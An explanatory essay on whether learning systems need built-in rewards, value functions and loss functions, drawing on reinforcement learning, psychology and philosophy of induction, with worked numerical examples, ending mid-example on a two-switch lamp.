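# Whether learning systems need built-in rewards and loss functions, and where these come from

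## What are rewards, value functions and losses, and who sets them?

A learning system improves at something through experience. A rat gets through a maze faster, for example, or a chess program learns to choose positions from which it tends to win. Something has to score the results to determine what counts as better, and in most systems that people have studied or built, at least part of the scoring was in place before learning began. Rats like sugar without having to learn to, and programmers specify that checkmate counts as a win. A built-in evaluator is a mechanism, fixed before learning starts, that scores a learner's states, actions or outputs. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked how much built-in evaluation a learner needs and where it comes from, but they use different words for its parts.

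Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

### Rewards, returns and value functions

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, divides a learner into a policy, a reward signal, a value function and sometimes a model of the environment. At each step, the learner is in some state, meaning whatever information it has about its situation, and it chooses an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and is in a new state. The reward function gives a number to each state or action. The policy gives the probability that the learner will choose each available action in each state.

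A later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or go home and recharge, which earns nothing. Training aims to raise the robot's return, the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

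G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. A robot with that setting would never go home to recharge, because even waiting occasionally brings it a can.

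The value of a state is the return that the learner can expect from there if it keeps to a given policy. A value function gives that number for every state:

v(s) = E[G | s]

E stands for the average over everything that might happen next under the policy. Value and reward can differ a good deal. The same chapter describes a grid of 25 squares on which a learner moves at random, with γ at 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the learner to the bottom row. Its value is only 8.8 because the learner tends to bump into the edge afterwards. The landing square has a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) is about 8.8. Another square gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it sends the learner to a better square. Every state's value equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This relation,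 called the Bellman equation, lets a learner improve its estimates one step at a time.

Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary. Values are predictions of reward, so without rewards there would be nothing to predict. But a learner can do without values. Genetic algorithms, for example, run many policies, keep the ones that collected the most reward, vary them and repeat. They never estimate the value of any state, though they still need rewards to select policies.

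The textbook's "reward hypothesis" is a conjecture that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* acknowledges that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions.

### A sound, then cheese

Learners rarely know the true values, so they start from guesses and correct them. The commonest correction uses a prediction error, the gap between the reward that the learner expected and what it got or now expects:

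δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

V(s) is the current estimate of the present state's value, V(s′) is the estimate for the next state, and r is the reward received in moving between them. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that each update corrects.

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. His version has no learning rate, so the mouse learns everything in one trial. With α at 0.5, γ at 1, a reward of 1 for the cheese and nothing further to expect after it, the learning takes longer:

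| Trial | Value of the sound before | Reward | Prediction error | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Each trial closes half of the remaining gap. If the cheese doesn't appear on a fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.875, and the value of the sound drops to about 0.44.

Now suppose the cheese keeps coming but, after the third trial, a light begins to come on before the sound. No reward arrives between the light and the sound, yet the error for the light is 0 + 0.875 − 0, and its value rises from 0 to about 0.44. A learned estimate is now driving further learning, which psychologists call secondary, or conditioned, reinforcement. These values still depend on the cheese, so if it stops for good, the value of the sound gradually falls to zero, and the value of the light then does too.

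So the mouse learns the values of the sound and the light, but the reward of 1 for cheese comes from outside the procedure, as do the learning rate, the discount rate and the update rule. Updating changes none of these. If the reward for cheese had been 0, every error would have been 0, and the sound could have come before the cheese a thousand times without gaining any value.

Some evidence suggests that brains do something similar. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in 1997 that the firing of dopamine neurons encodes the prediction error. These neurons fire in a burst when a reward is unexpected. After training, the burst moves to the cue that predicts the reward, and firing dips if the reward doesn't come. The fit is imperfect, because simple versions of the rule imply that when a reward comes early, firing should also dip at the time the reward was due, and this doesn't happen.

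### Losses: labelled examples and next words

A reward scores only what the learner did, so a reinforcement learner has to try the alternatives to find out whether they were better. Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the right answer. A loss function scores how wrong an output is, and training lowers that score. An "objective" is any quantity that a learning process raises or lowers, whether reward or loss.

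*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) lists recognising a face and sorting mail among the tasks of this type. A smaller task is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A program counts the cheerful words in a review, multiplies the count by a weight w, and adds a constant b to get z. It then uses the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) to turn z into a probability that the review is positive. Both w and b start at 0, so the first review, which has two cheerful words, gets a probability of 0.5. A person has labelled this review positive. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label, which here is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

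The program reduces the loss by moving w and b against the slope. For this loss, the slope with respect to w is the probability minus the label (1 for positive), times the word count, or (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1. The slope with respect to b is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes w to 0.1 and b to 0.05. The same review now gets a probability of 0.56, and the loss falls to 0.58. Training repeats this over many reviews. The program estimates w and b, but a person supplied the label, and whoever set up the training supplied the formula for the loss.

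Language models learn in much the same way, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible label. In the companion chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that, given "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next word is "all", and 2.53 if it is "that".

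Suppose the word is "all", and treat these four words as the whole vocabulary. Each probability comes from a score. Following the slope of the loss, the update raises the score for "all" by 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 and lowers every other word's score by that word's probability. This raises the probability of "all" to 0.64 and reduces the loss to 0.45. A real network changes the scores indirectly, through small changes to the many weights that produce them.

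Nobody has to label anything in this case, because the text itself contains the next word, so the evaluator is easy to overlook. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn a lot from predicting the next word, from the fact that peonies are flowers to the square root of 4. But people chose the text, the next word as the thing to score, and the logarithm used to score it, and training doesn't change those choices.

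### Inside the animal, outside the learner

The reward is described as something a mouse receives, even though the mouse's own brain produces the signal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* follows the convention that anything a learner cannot change at will belongs to its environment, even if it is inside the same body. The computation of reward always counts as part of the environment because it defines the task. A learner with free control over its own reward could give itself the maximum reward for doing nothing.

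Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the picture to animals by splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the skin. The internal environment is everything in the animal except the part that learns and decides, and it produces all reward signals. Cheese, for example, is an object in the external environment, but the brain generates the reward signal when the animal tastes it. The signal's strength depends on hunger as well as on the cheese. The single number r is a simplification here, because many brain systems assess how good or bad a thing is, and one master signal is unlikely to exist.

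The word "value" needs similar care, because writers use it for at least three different things:

- A learned estimate of the reward to come. This is what a value function contains, and it is the sense in which the sound acquired value for the mouse. A $20 bill has value in this sense too.
- An innate evaluation. Sweetness and pain are rewarding or punishing without any prior learning. In the mathematics they belong to the reward function and have nothing to do with the value function, whatever the name suggests. Psychologists call such outcomes primary reinforcers; another name is innate incentives.
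- What a person cares about. Someone may want to prove a theorem, or want their children to flourish, for its own sake.

How the last of these relates to the others is disputed. According to the view de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, the human reward function consists of the innate signals, which would make love and science means to them. According to a rival, goal-based view, the reward is achieving the things people have come to want for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx rejects both views and treats innate signals as evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. "Basic value" is his own technical term and refers to none of the three things in the list.

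### An outer process and an inner one

Something has to choose the reward function or loss, and this can be described as two processes, one inside the other. In the inner process, a learner adjusts its value function, policy or weights to suit a fixed objective. The outer process chooses that objective by judging whole learners on a measure called the fitness function. For animals, the outer process is natural selection and the measure is reproductive success. For a robot, the outer process is often an engineer trying a reward function, watching what the robot learns to do, and trying another.

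Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, describe both levels as searches. The outer search, which they also define formally, looks for a primary reward function that serves learners well across a range of environments. The inner search looks, within one lifetime, for a value function that suits the learner's own environment. The two searches can use different measures of success. In their simulations, fitness is the undiscounted number of meals in a lifetime, while the learner discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99.

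"Given" therefore means given to a particular process. The reward for sweetness is fixed while a single mouse learns, but it can vary as mice evolve. The outer process here is natural selection, which also has a standard, although nobody chose it. Animals that leave more offspring become more common.

The mouse, the review sorter and the language model all began with a standard of success that they had not learned. The question is whether every learner must begin with one. A sound can acquire value through learning, and so can a light that comes before the sound, so perhaps a learner could acquire its whole standard in a similar way. Or perhaps some part must always come from elsewhere, because learning a standard would require an earlier standard to learn it by, and so on without end. If some part must be built in, it might be a long list of particular tastes, pains and fears, or one general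 rule, such as to predict what comes next. Either way, some process must have put it there, whether evolution, design or an automated search. A further question is how far a built-in standard determines what the learner will end up pursuing.

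## Why can learning not supply its own standard of success all the way down?

A sound can acquire value from the cheese that follows it, and the cheese may have acquired its value in the same way from something earlier. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue briefly that this can't go on indefinitely. When learning changes an animal's behaviour, something has to guide the changes by evaluating how the animal's actions affect its reproductive fitness. They call this a "motivation system". If the animal learned that evaluation, another one had to guide that learning. At least one evaluation must therefore be unlearned to avoid an infinite regress.

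With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Learning that reliably improves behaviour needs an evaluation to guide it.
2. Any such evaluation is either learned or unlearned.
3. Acquiring a good evaluation by learning is itself an improvement, so by step 1 a further evaluation had to guide it.
4. A series of evaluations can't go back forever or run in a circle.
5. So every series ends in an evaluation that the learner did not learn.

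Step 1 includes the word "reliably" because a learner that changes at random will sometimes improve, but it has no way to keep the improvements and drop the rest. In step 4, there must have been an earliest learned standard because animals live for a limited time and learning takes some of it. The conclusion applies to each series separately. One might end in the taste of sugar and another in pain, and the argument doesn't show that they share a single source.

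### From the law of effect to Dennett's inner environment

The idea behind step 1 is about a century older than computer simulations of it. In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed what became known as the law of effect: animals tend to repeat actions that lead to "satisfying" states and avoid those that lead to "annoying" ones. Two years earlier, James Mark Baldwin had asked how an organism picks out the useful changes from all those it could undergo in its lifetime. He answered that beneficial stimulation brings pleasure, and that organisms repeat the movements that renew the pleasure.

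Batali and Grundy point out that Baldwin conflated "pleasant" with "beneficial", which have different meanings. An animal can't detect pleasure in its environment the way it detects heat, so a species has to evolve the tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that help it reproduce.

In *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1978), Daniel Dennett explains how natural selection could supply a standard of success for learning. He begins with creatures whose behaviour is entirely wired in, and selection keeps those whose wiring suits their surroundings. Later, some creatures appear whose behaviour can change during their lives. This helps them only if they keep the good changes, so Dennett supposes that certain events inside them, which he calls reinforcers, make whatever behaviour came just before more likely to recur. In some mutants the reinforcers strengthen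 harmful behaviour, and in others they make no difference. A few happen to have reinforcers that are normally set off by food, water or sexual contact, and these creatures survive and pass on an ability to learn.

These creatures still have to try each action in the world, which is slow and can be fatal. Dennett next proposes an "inner environment", a region of the brain that gives feedback on possible actions before the animal carries them out. Selection favours animals whose inner environments give mostly positive feedback on actions that would have turned out well. The inner environment then selects among actions in place of the outer environment, much as pain does some of the selecting that death would otherwise do.

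Dennett adds that the inner environment need not be entirely innate. Experience can reshape it, so that an animal learns how to learn better. The regress starts here, because something has to select among the possible inner environments. Dennett ends it with natural selection, which has no purposes or intelligence of its own. He regards that as essential, because a theory that explains intelligence by a clever selector in the head leaves the selector's cleverness unexplained.

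### Two levers and two critics

Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one delivers an orange-flavoured drink with sugar, and the right one a lime-flavoured drink without sugar. A "taste critic" gives each flavour a score immediately, and the agent presses the lever whose flavour has the higher score. Both scores start at 0. After the agent swallows the drink, a "gut critic" scores it +1 if it has sugar and −1 if it doesn't. The taste critic's score for that flavour then moves halfway towards the gut critic's score. In reinforcement learning terms, the gut critic is a reward function and the taste critic is a learned value function.

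After three tries of each lever, orange has a taste score of 0.875 and lime has −0.875. The agent settles on the left lever. Now reverse the gut critic, so that sugar gets −1 and its absence gets +1, and leave everything else alone:

| Press after the reversal | Lever pressed | Taste score for orange afterwards | Taste score for lime afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | −0.063 | −0.875 |
| 2 | Left | −0.531 | −0.875 |
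| 3 | Left | −0.766 | −0.875 |
| 4 | Left | −0.883 | −0.875 |
| 5 | Right | −0.883 | 0.063 |
| 6 | Right | −0.883 | 0.531 |

The agent keeps pressing left for a while because the taste critic has not finished updating, and this looks like habit. It switches on the fifth press and never switches back. If the agent needs sugar to live, it will starve while the gut critic scores every drink at +1.

Reversing the taste critic has only a temporary effect. If we restore the gut critic and swap the two learned scores, orange has −0.875 and lime has 0.875. The agent goes to the right lever and gets no sugar, so the score for lime falls by the same steps as before. After four presses the agent returns to the left lever and stays there. The error in the learned critic gets corrected because the gut critic keeps evaluating the results. Nothing in this agent can correct an error in the gut critic, because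 the agent has no standard by which it would count as an error.

Another critic could train the gut critic, perhaps by scoring changes in body weight. The gut critic would then recover from being reversed too. But reversing the weight critic would permanently change the agent's behaviour, so the extra layer only moves the vulnerable point up one level.

If the critics train each other instead, they still rely on an unlearned standard, although it is harder to see. Suppose the taste critic gives orange 0.2, the gut critic gives it 0.6, and each score moves halfway towards the other. Both become 0.4. If both had started at 0, they would have stayed there, and if both had started negative, they would have settled on a negative score, marking orange as bad. The shared score comes from the starting scores, which neither critic learned.

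Batali and Grundy built simulated agents with a simpler version of this layout. One network chooses an action, and a second scores the resulting situation. If the score is above 0.5, the action counts as correct and training makes it more likely; otherwise training makes it less likely. The scoring network's weights are inherited and stay fixed for life. The agents receive no information about their fitness, so learning helps them only if evolution has already brought the scores roughly into line with fitness, which it did in some of the simulations.

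### Is the law of effect circular?

Step 1 depends on what "evaluation" means, and psychologists long argued over the same difficulty in the law of effect. Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that an animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that a critic could reduce this to "The animal does what it does because it does it". He admitted that this parody was probably not entirely fair, but experimenters usually identified what satisfied an animal by seeing what it learned from, and he thought they could not then use satisfaction to explain the learning.

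The same objection would defeat the regress argument if "evaluation" meant whatever made the learning go well. Step 1 would then be true by definition, and we could learn nothing about animals or machines from the conclusion.

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered with a story about a scientist from Mars who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings the rat nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right and takes it into a box with knots in the wood and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies all of these and finds that only the seeds matter, and much less if the rat has just eaten.

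So far the Martian has a law about one turn in one maze. He then finds that the seeds also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling, and that other things that work as rewards in one task also work in others. Meehl called this generalisation the Weak Law of Effect: anything that strengthens one response will strengthen any other response the animal can learn.

The Weak Law could be false. If something strengthened a rat's lever-pressing but not its chain-pulling, and the rat was already known to be capable of both, that would count against it. Meehl made an exception for cases where a stronger response interferes. A very hungry cat will hardly learn to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, because it will eat the liver first. Apart from such cases, seeds can explain why a particular rat learned a particular turn, just as a spring can explain why a door keeps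 closing.

Meehl's test also works for evaluators. If we know that the gut critic rewards sugar, we can predict before running the experiment that the agent will learn a new task that ends in sugar. This gives "evaluator" a meaning that doesn't depend on the learning it is supposed to explain.

This keeps the argument from being empty, but it doesn't establish step 1. The Weak Law describes what happens when a reinforcer is present, while step 1 requires something closer to the reverse, that improvement doesn't occur without one. Meehl called that claim the Strong Law of Effect and described it as a "rash inductive leap". He argued only that it had factual content.

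Some findings fit the Strong Law poorly from the start. For example, rats that have explored a maze without any reward can later go quickly to food in it, which psychologists call latent learning. Dennett complained that behaviourists explained this by proposing a curiosity drive whose reduction was rewarding, with no grounds except that their theory required it. Meehl was stricter, requiring anyone who claimed a hidden reward to identify the event that followed the response and use evidence from other situations to show why it should be rewarding.

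### Does all learning need an evaluator?

Dennett argued for step 1, that all genuine learning involves generating candidates and testing them, without relying on evidence from rats. Learning gives a system a new design, and the information that picks out this design from all the others must have come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied all of it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system was only unfolding, as a caterpillar does. In every other case, something arbitrary contributed, either random variation inside the system or whatever happened to reach it from outside. Arbitrary contributions will do no better than chance unless the old design can reject the bad ones.

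Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, offers classical conditioning as a counterexample. This is how Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell that regularly preceded food. Three neurons are enough for a simple version. One fires when there is food, another when the bell rings, and both connect to a third that produces salivation. At first, only the food neuron's link is strong enough to set off the third neuron. The links follow Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection between neurons that fire together. If the third neuron needs an input of 1, the bell's link starts at 0.2, and each pairing of bell and food adds 0.2, then the bell alone produces salivation after four pairings.

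Classical conditioning does not register whether salivating did the dog any good. Godfrey-Smith argues that an animal could learn usefully this way even if it could not tell good outcomes from bad ones at all. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can learn by classical conditioning. In the survey he uses, nobody had shown that it could also learn from the consequences of its own actions, though he warns that a lack of reports is only weak evidence that the worm can't do it.

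This learning is still useful because of something unlearned, the dog's response to food. If evolution had wired the food neuron to gagging, the dog would have learned to gag at the bell just as easily. In the two-lever case, an animal that learns only by association could discover that sugar follows a press of the left lever. It would then expect sugar whenever the lever went down, but as Godfrey-Smith notes, that expectation gives it no reason to press.

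In habituation, which is simpler still, a sea anemone that reacts strongly to a first touch reacts less and less to repeated harmless ones. A rule that cuts the response by a fifth each time takes it from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, without assessing anything. The rule is useful because things that keep happening to an anemone are mostly safe to ignore, and it would work badly for the animal where they weren't.

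Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs given new evidence, doesn't need a reward either. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses equally likely, that a lever turns on a lamp 80 per cent of the time or that it does so 20 per cent of the time. If the lamp comes on once, the probability of the 80 per cent hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and if it comes on again, to 0.94. The learner needs its starting odds, its list of hypotheses and the rule for combining them with evidence. It doesn't need to prefer the lamp on or off, and learning how the lever works gives it no reason to.

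In all three cases, the update rule is fixed in advance. If the learner had learned that rule, another rule would have governed the change, so a regress of rules also has to stop at an unlearned one. That last rule need not be an evaluator. An evaluator rates a result as better or worse, and the learner changes according to the rating. Hebb's rule, by contrast, strengthens the link between two neurons when they fire together, regardless of what follows.

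One reply is that an objective is present in the mathematics even if no part of the learner computes it. For a neuron whose output y is its input x multiplied by the connection strength w, the simplest form of Hebb's rule adds to w an amount proportional to xy. Since xy is also the slope of ½y² with respect to w, the rule acts as if its objective were to maximize the size of the output, whether positive or negative. Bayes's rule can also be described as minimizing a loss. If the starting odds are right, no other way of revising them gives a lower average logarithmic loss, the measure used for language models.

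These descriptions are correct and can help in working out what a rule will do, but they are poor support for step 1. If a learner counts as having an evaluator whenever a mathematician can find a quantity that its updates happen to raise, the claim comes close to being empty again, which was Postman's complaint. A learner can also have an evaluator without its updates following the slope of any single quantity. The mouse with the light, the sound and the cheese plainly has an evaluator, the reward for cheese. But the value of the sound affects how the value of the light changes, and not the other way round. If the two updates followed the slope of a single quantity, they would have to influence each other equally.

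Dennett could draw on his own argument to reply to Godfrey-Smith that much of what reaches an animal's senses is arbitrary, and that a Hebbian link filters it by strengthening only when inputs coincide. But this filter doesn't test results, and Godfrey-Smith argues, against some of Dennett's later writing, that a process can work by variation and selection only if something assesses consequences. He agrees that natural selection built classical conditioning, but he thinks conditioning is itself a different kind of process, in which the pattern in the world shapes the link directly. That seems the better description, and it means that step 1 is false of learning in general.

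Step 1 holds for a narrower class of learners, those that try actions and keep the ones that turn out well. The philosopher David Spurrett, in *Affording Affordances*, argues that such a learner has to judge whether its present state is better or worse than some reference state. Otherwise it has no basis for adjusting its habits. For these learners, the regress argument shows that there must be a built-in evaluator. For learning as a whole, it supports only the weaker conclusion that something unlearned must explain why the changes tend to be improvements. That could be an evaluator, an update rule or a ready-made response to food.

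### Where the chain can stop

The most direct way to end the regress is with an innate scorer like the gut critic. It gives sugar +1, and the animal has no further standard for judging that score. But this does not explain why sugar is rewarded.

The standard might also come from the learner's own condition. Spurrett suggests that the reference state might be the reward the learner expected, and expectations are learned. A body could likewise compare its temperature or blood sugar with a normal level and count any move towards that level as good. Such a standard adapts to circumstances, so water is highly rewarding for a thirsty animal and hardly rewarding for one that has just drunk.

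Even so, something has to determine which quantities matter and which direction is better. Expecting a reward of 0.5 and getting 1 is good news only because more reward already counted as better. Something also has to set the normal level. If it drifted towards the body's recent level, a starving animal would soon count starvation as normal and have no reason to look for food. Proposed agents that choose their own objectives have the same problem, because they need some basis for the choice.

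The series can also end outside the learner. Spurrett describes a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but not its own eggs while it is laying them. A hormone released during laying stops its mouth from moving. No part of the slug represents eating its eggs as bad. Slugs that ate their offspring left fewer descendants, and the slugs alive today have the hormone. The method is crude, since a laying slug also can't eat other food within reach.

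A theory can include both this kind of selection and innate scorers, because they explain different things. The gut critic scores each drink, and natural selection explains why animals have a gut critic that favours sugar. Nobody chose natural selection's standard, so the series needs no further evaluator behind it. If a human designs the scorer, the series passes through another learner before it reaches evolution, because the designer's own standards are partly learned.

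In machines, the outside scorer can be easy to miss. Batali and Grundy give the example of a well-known 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which learning speeds up evolution. Hinton and Nowlan decided what would count as the solution, and the program signaled to each simulated organism when it had found the solution and should stop, even though the organisms appear to search by themselves.

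### How much the argument settles

The regress argument does not settle how many standards must be innate. A single innate preference for sugar would satisfy its conclusion, and so would several hundred separate tastes and fears. Dennett lists food, water, sexual contact and bodily well-being as likely positive reinforcers and injury and deprivation as negative ones, then adds that there could be many more. The argument also does not cover the other things a learner must start with. For example, the two-lever agent has to treat two presses of the left lever as the same action, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that such judgements of similarity must begin from something innate.

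The argument also doesn't limit what the evaluator can favour. The reversed gut critic ended the series as well as the original did. An evaluator that led its owner to starve would still be unlearned, and only selection or a designer would remove it.

Unlearned evaluations can still change. An evaluator that follows a fixed rule can score the same sunflower seeds high before a meal and low after it. Some innate evaluations might also appear only as an animal matures.

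It is also uncertain whether the evaluator must produce a single number, as the reward function in reinforcement learning does. Batali and Grundy's learning rule uses only whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a verdict of right or wrong is enough for it. An animal could also have one evaluator for food and another for water, with no common scale, as long as it never had to choose between them.

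Spurrett describes experiments by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which rats chose between two levers. One gave rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain and the other gave sugar solution, and sometimes a lever gave both. The rats traded the rewards off quite finely as the amounts changed. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain must represent the value of everything that competes for an animal's behaviour on a single scale.

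Spurrett needs only a weaker claim than that "must", namely that a common scale is a good way to choose. He cites recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people as evidence that brains do use one for many kinds of choice. Using a common scale is compatible with Singh and colleagues' doubt about a single master reward signal. Several innate evaluators could each score their own kind of outcome, and the brain could combine their scores only when it had to pick an action.

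## What must be fixed about the inputs before a loss can guide learning?

Prediction only partly escapes the regress, because the data don't supply the whole standard of success. A learner that predicts tomorrow's temperature needs no innate liking for warm days, because it can compare its prediction with tomorrow's thermometer reading. But something has to turn those two numbers into a score. The learner also has to apply what it learned on Tuesday to Wednesday, when conditions are never quite the same.

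### The best guess for 0, 0, 0 and 10

Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 10 on four occasions, and a learner must summarize them with a single guess. Squared error squares the difference between the guess and each value, while absolute error uses only the size of that difference.

| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 3.75 |
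| 10 | 75 | 7.5 |

A guess of 2.5, the mean of the outcomes, has the lowest squared error, and a guess of 0, the median, has the lowest absolute error. Raising the guess from 0 to 1 moves it further from three outcomes and closer to only one, so the absolute error rises. The squared error falls because squaring gives the one big miss much more weight. A third loss might weight each unit of guessing too low four times as heavily as each unit of guessing too high. The best guess is then 10, since each unit increase up to that point adds 3 to the total loss and subtracts 4.

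The four numbers give no reason to prefer one of these losses over the others. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how much the choice can matter, using a simulated asset price and three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge, but also knew that absolute error would be the measure and so forecast the median, had an absolute error of 0.86.

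Gneiting concluded that asking for the "best" forecast means little without specifying either the loss or the target, such as the mean. Naming the target still leaves a choice of loss, because forecasting the mean minimizes the expected value of a family of losses, including squared error. Some targets have no suitable loss, such as conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of how bad the worst cases are on average.

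### Scoring the next word

A text can supply right answers for tasks other than predicting the next word, such as predicting the next letter or a word missing from the middle of a sentence.

How to score the model's predictions is a separate decision. Suppose that "a cup of" continues with "tea" 60 per cent of the time and with "coffee" otherwise. If the model names one word and loses a point when it is wrong, the best policy is always to name "tea". A model that assigned "tea" a probability of 60 per cent would then score the same as one that assigned it 99 per cent. We could instead ask for the probability of each word, and award the model whatever probability it assigned to the word that appeared. A model that assigns 0.6 to "tea" and 0.4 to "coffee" then earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but one that assigns 1 to "tea" earns 0.6, so this score rewards exaggerated probabilities.

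Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't improve its expected score by stating probabilities other than the ones it believes, and strictly proper if doing so always makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic loss used for language models is strictly proper. In the tea example, the average loss is 0.67 for a model that gives tea a probability of 0.6, 0.98 for one that gives it 0.9, and infinite for one that gives coffee a probability of zero. The squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0) is also strictly proper.

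Propriety eliminates some bad scores but leaves many good ones, which can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose a word appears 1 per cent of the time, and Model A gives it a probability of 0.01 per cent while Model B gives it 5 per cent. B has the lower logarithmic loss (0.081 against 0.092), but A has the lower squared error (0.0100 against 0.0115). Real models always have some errors, so the choice between proper scores affects which errors training removes first. Whether A or B is preferable depends on how much harm it does to treat a rare event as almost impossible.

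A proper scoring rule can also ignore most of a forecast. If we score only the mean by squared error, a forecaster who gives 0 a 75% chance and 10 a 25% chance gets the same score as one who is certain of 2.5. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) leaves the decision maker to choose which feature of the forecast matters and which score best reflects the consequences of being wrong. An automated search could make those choices instead, but it would need its own way of comparing losses.

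### Red circles and grue emeralds

Even a fixed loss scores answers only on cases where the learner gets feedback, but learning is useful because it changes the answers on other cases.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, illustrated the problem with an animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle. The animal will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The reward doesn't explain this difference, because the animal hasn't been rewarded for responding to either shape. Quine inferred that the animal must already have a "spacing of qualities" in which red circles are closer to pink ellipses than to blue triangles. Without one, every new stimulus would be equally similar to the red circle, and the animal could never form a habit.

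The animal must have some of the spacing before it learns anything, because it needs one similarity to learn another. If we reward it for responding to pink ellipses and not for blue triangles, the next pink ellipse will still be a slightly different size or shade, or fall on a different part of the eye. The lesson applies only if the animal already treats the new ellipse as similar to the earlier ones.

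Physical resemblance doesn't determine which similarities matter for a response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives the example of a driver who meets two almost identical scenes, one with a red traffic light and the other with a green one. That small difference matters more to the driver's response than everything the scenes share. Quine later defined two stimuli as perceptually similar for an animal if they tend to lead to the same response. He accepted that similarity defined this way can't explain the response, a limit much like the one Postman saw in the law of effect. The explanation would have to come from the nervous system.

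The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made the same difficulty sharper with an invented word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it as follows, for some fixed future time t:

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence perfectly. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue. In machine learning terms, both rules have zero training loss, and no number of emeralds examined before t can separate them. Examining new emeralds after t would rule out this version of grue, but not versions with a later t.

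Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition by showing that "green" can be defined the same way. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", a green thing is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The form of the definitions alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one pair of words.

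Goodman thought that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. That explanation applies to a community with a long history of predicting things, but not to a newborn animal or a freshly initialised network, which has no past predictions. Such a learner needs a starting point, which Quine's innate spacing can provide. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine said this spacing was presumably a product of natural selection, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature. He also thought it changes as a person matures, and again as science finds groupings that work better, so the learner isn't bound to its starting point.

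### Two switches and a lamp

A lamp has two switches. It is off when both are down and on when either one is up. Nobody has tried both up.

| First switch | Second switch | Lamp | "Either switch" rule | Staircase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off | Off | Off |
| Down | Up | On | On | On |
| Up | Down | On | On | On |
| Up | Up | Not tried | On | Off |

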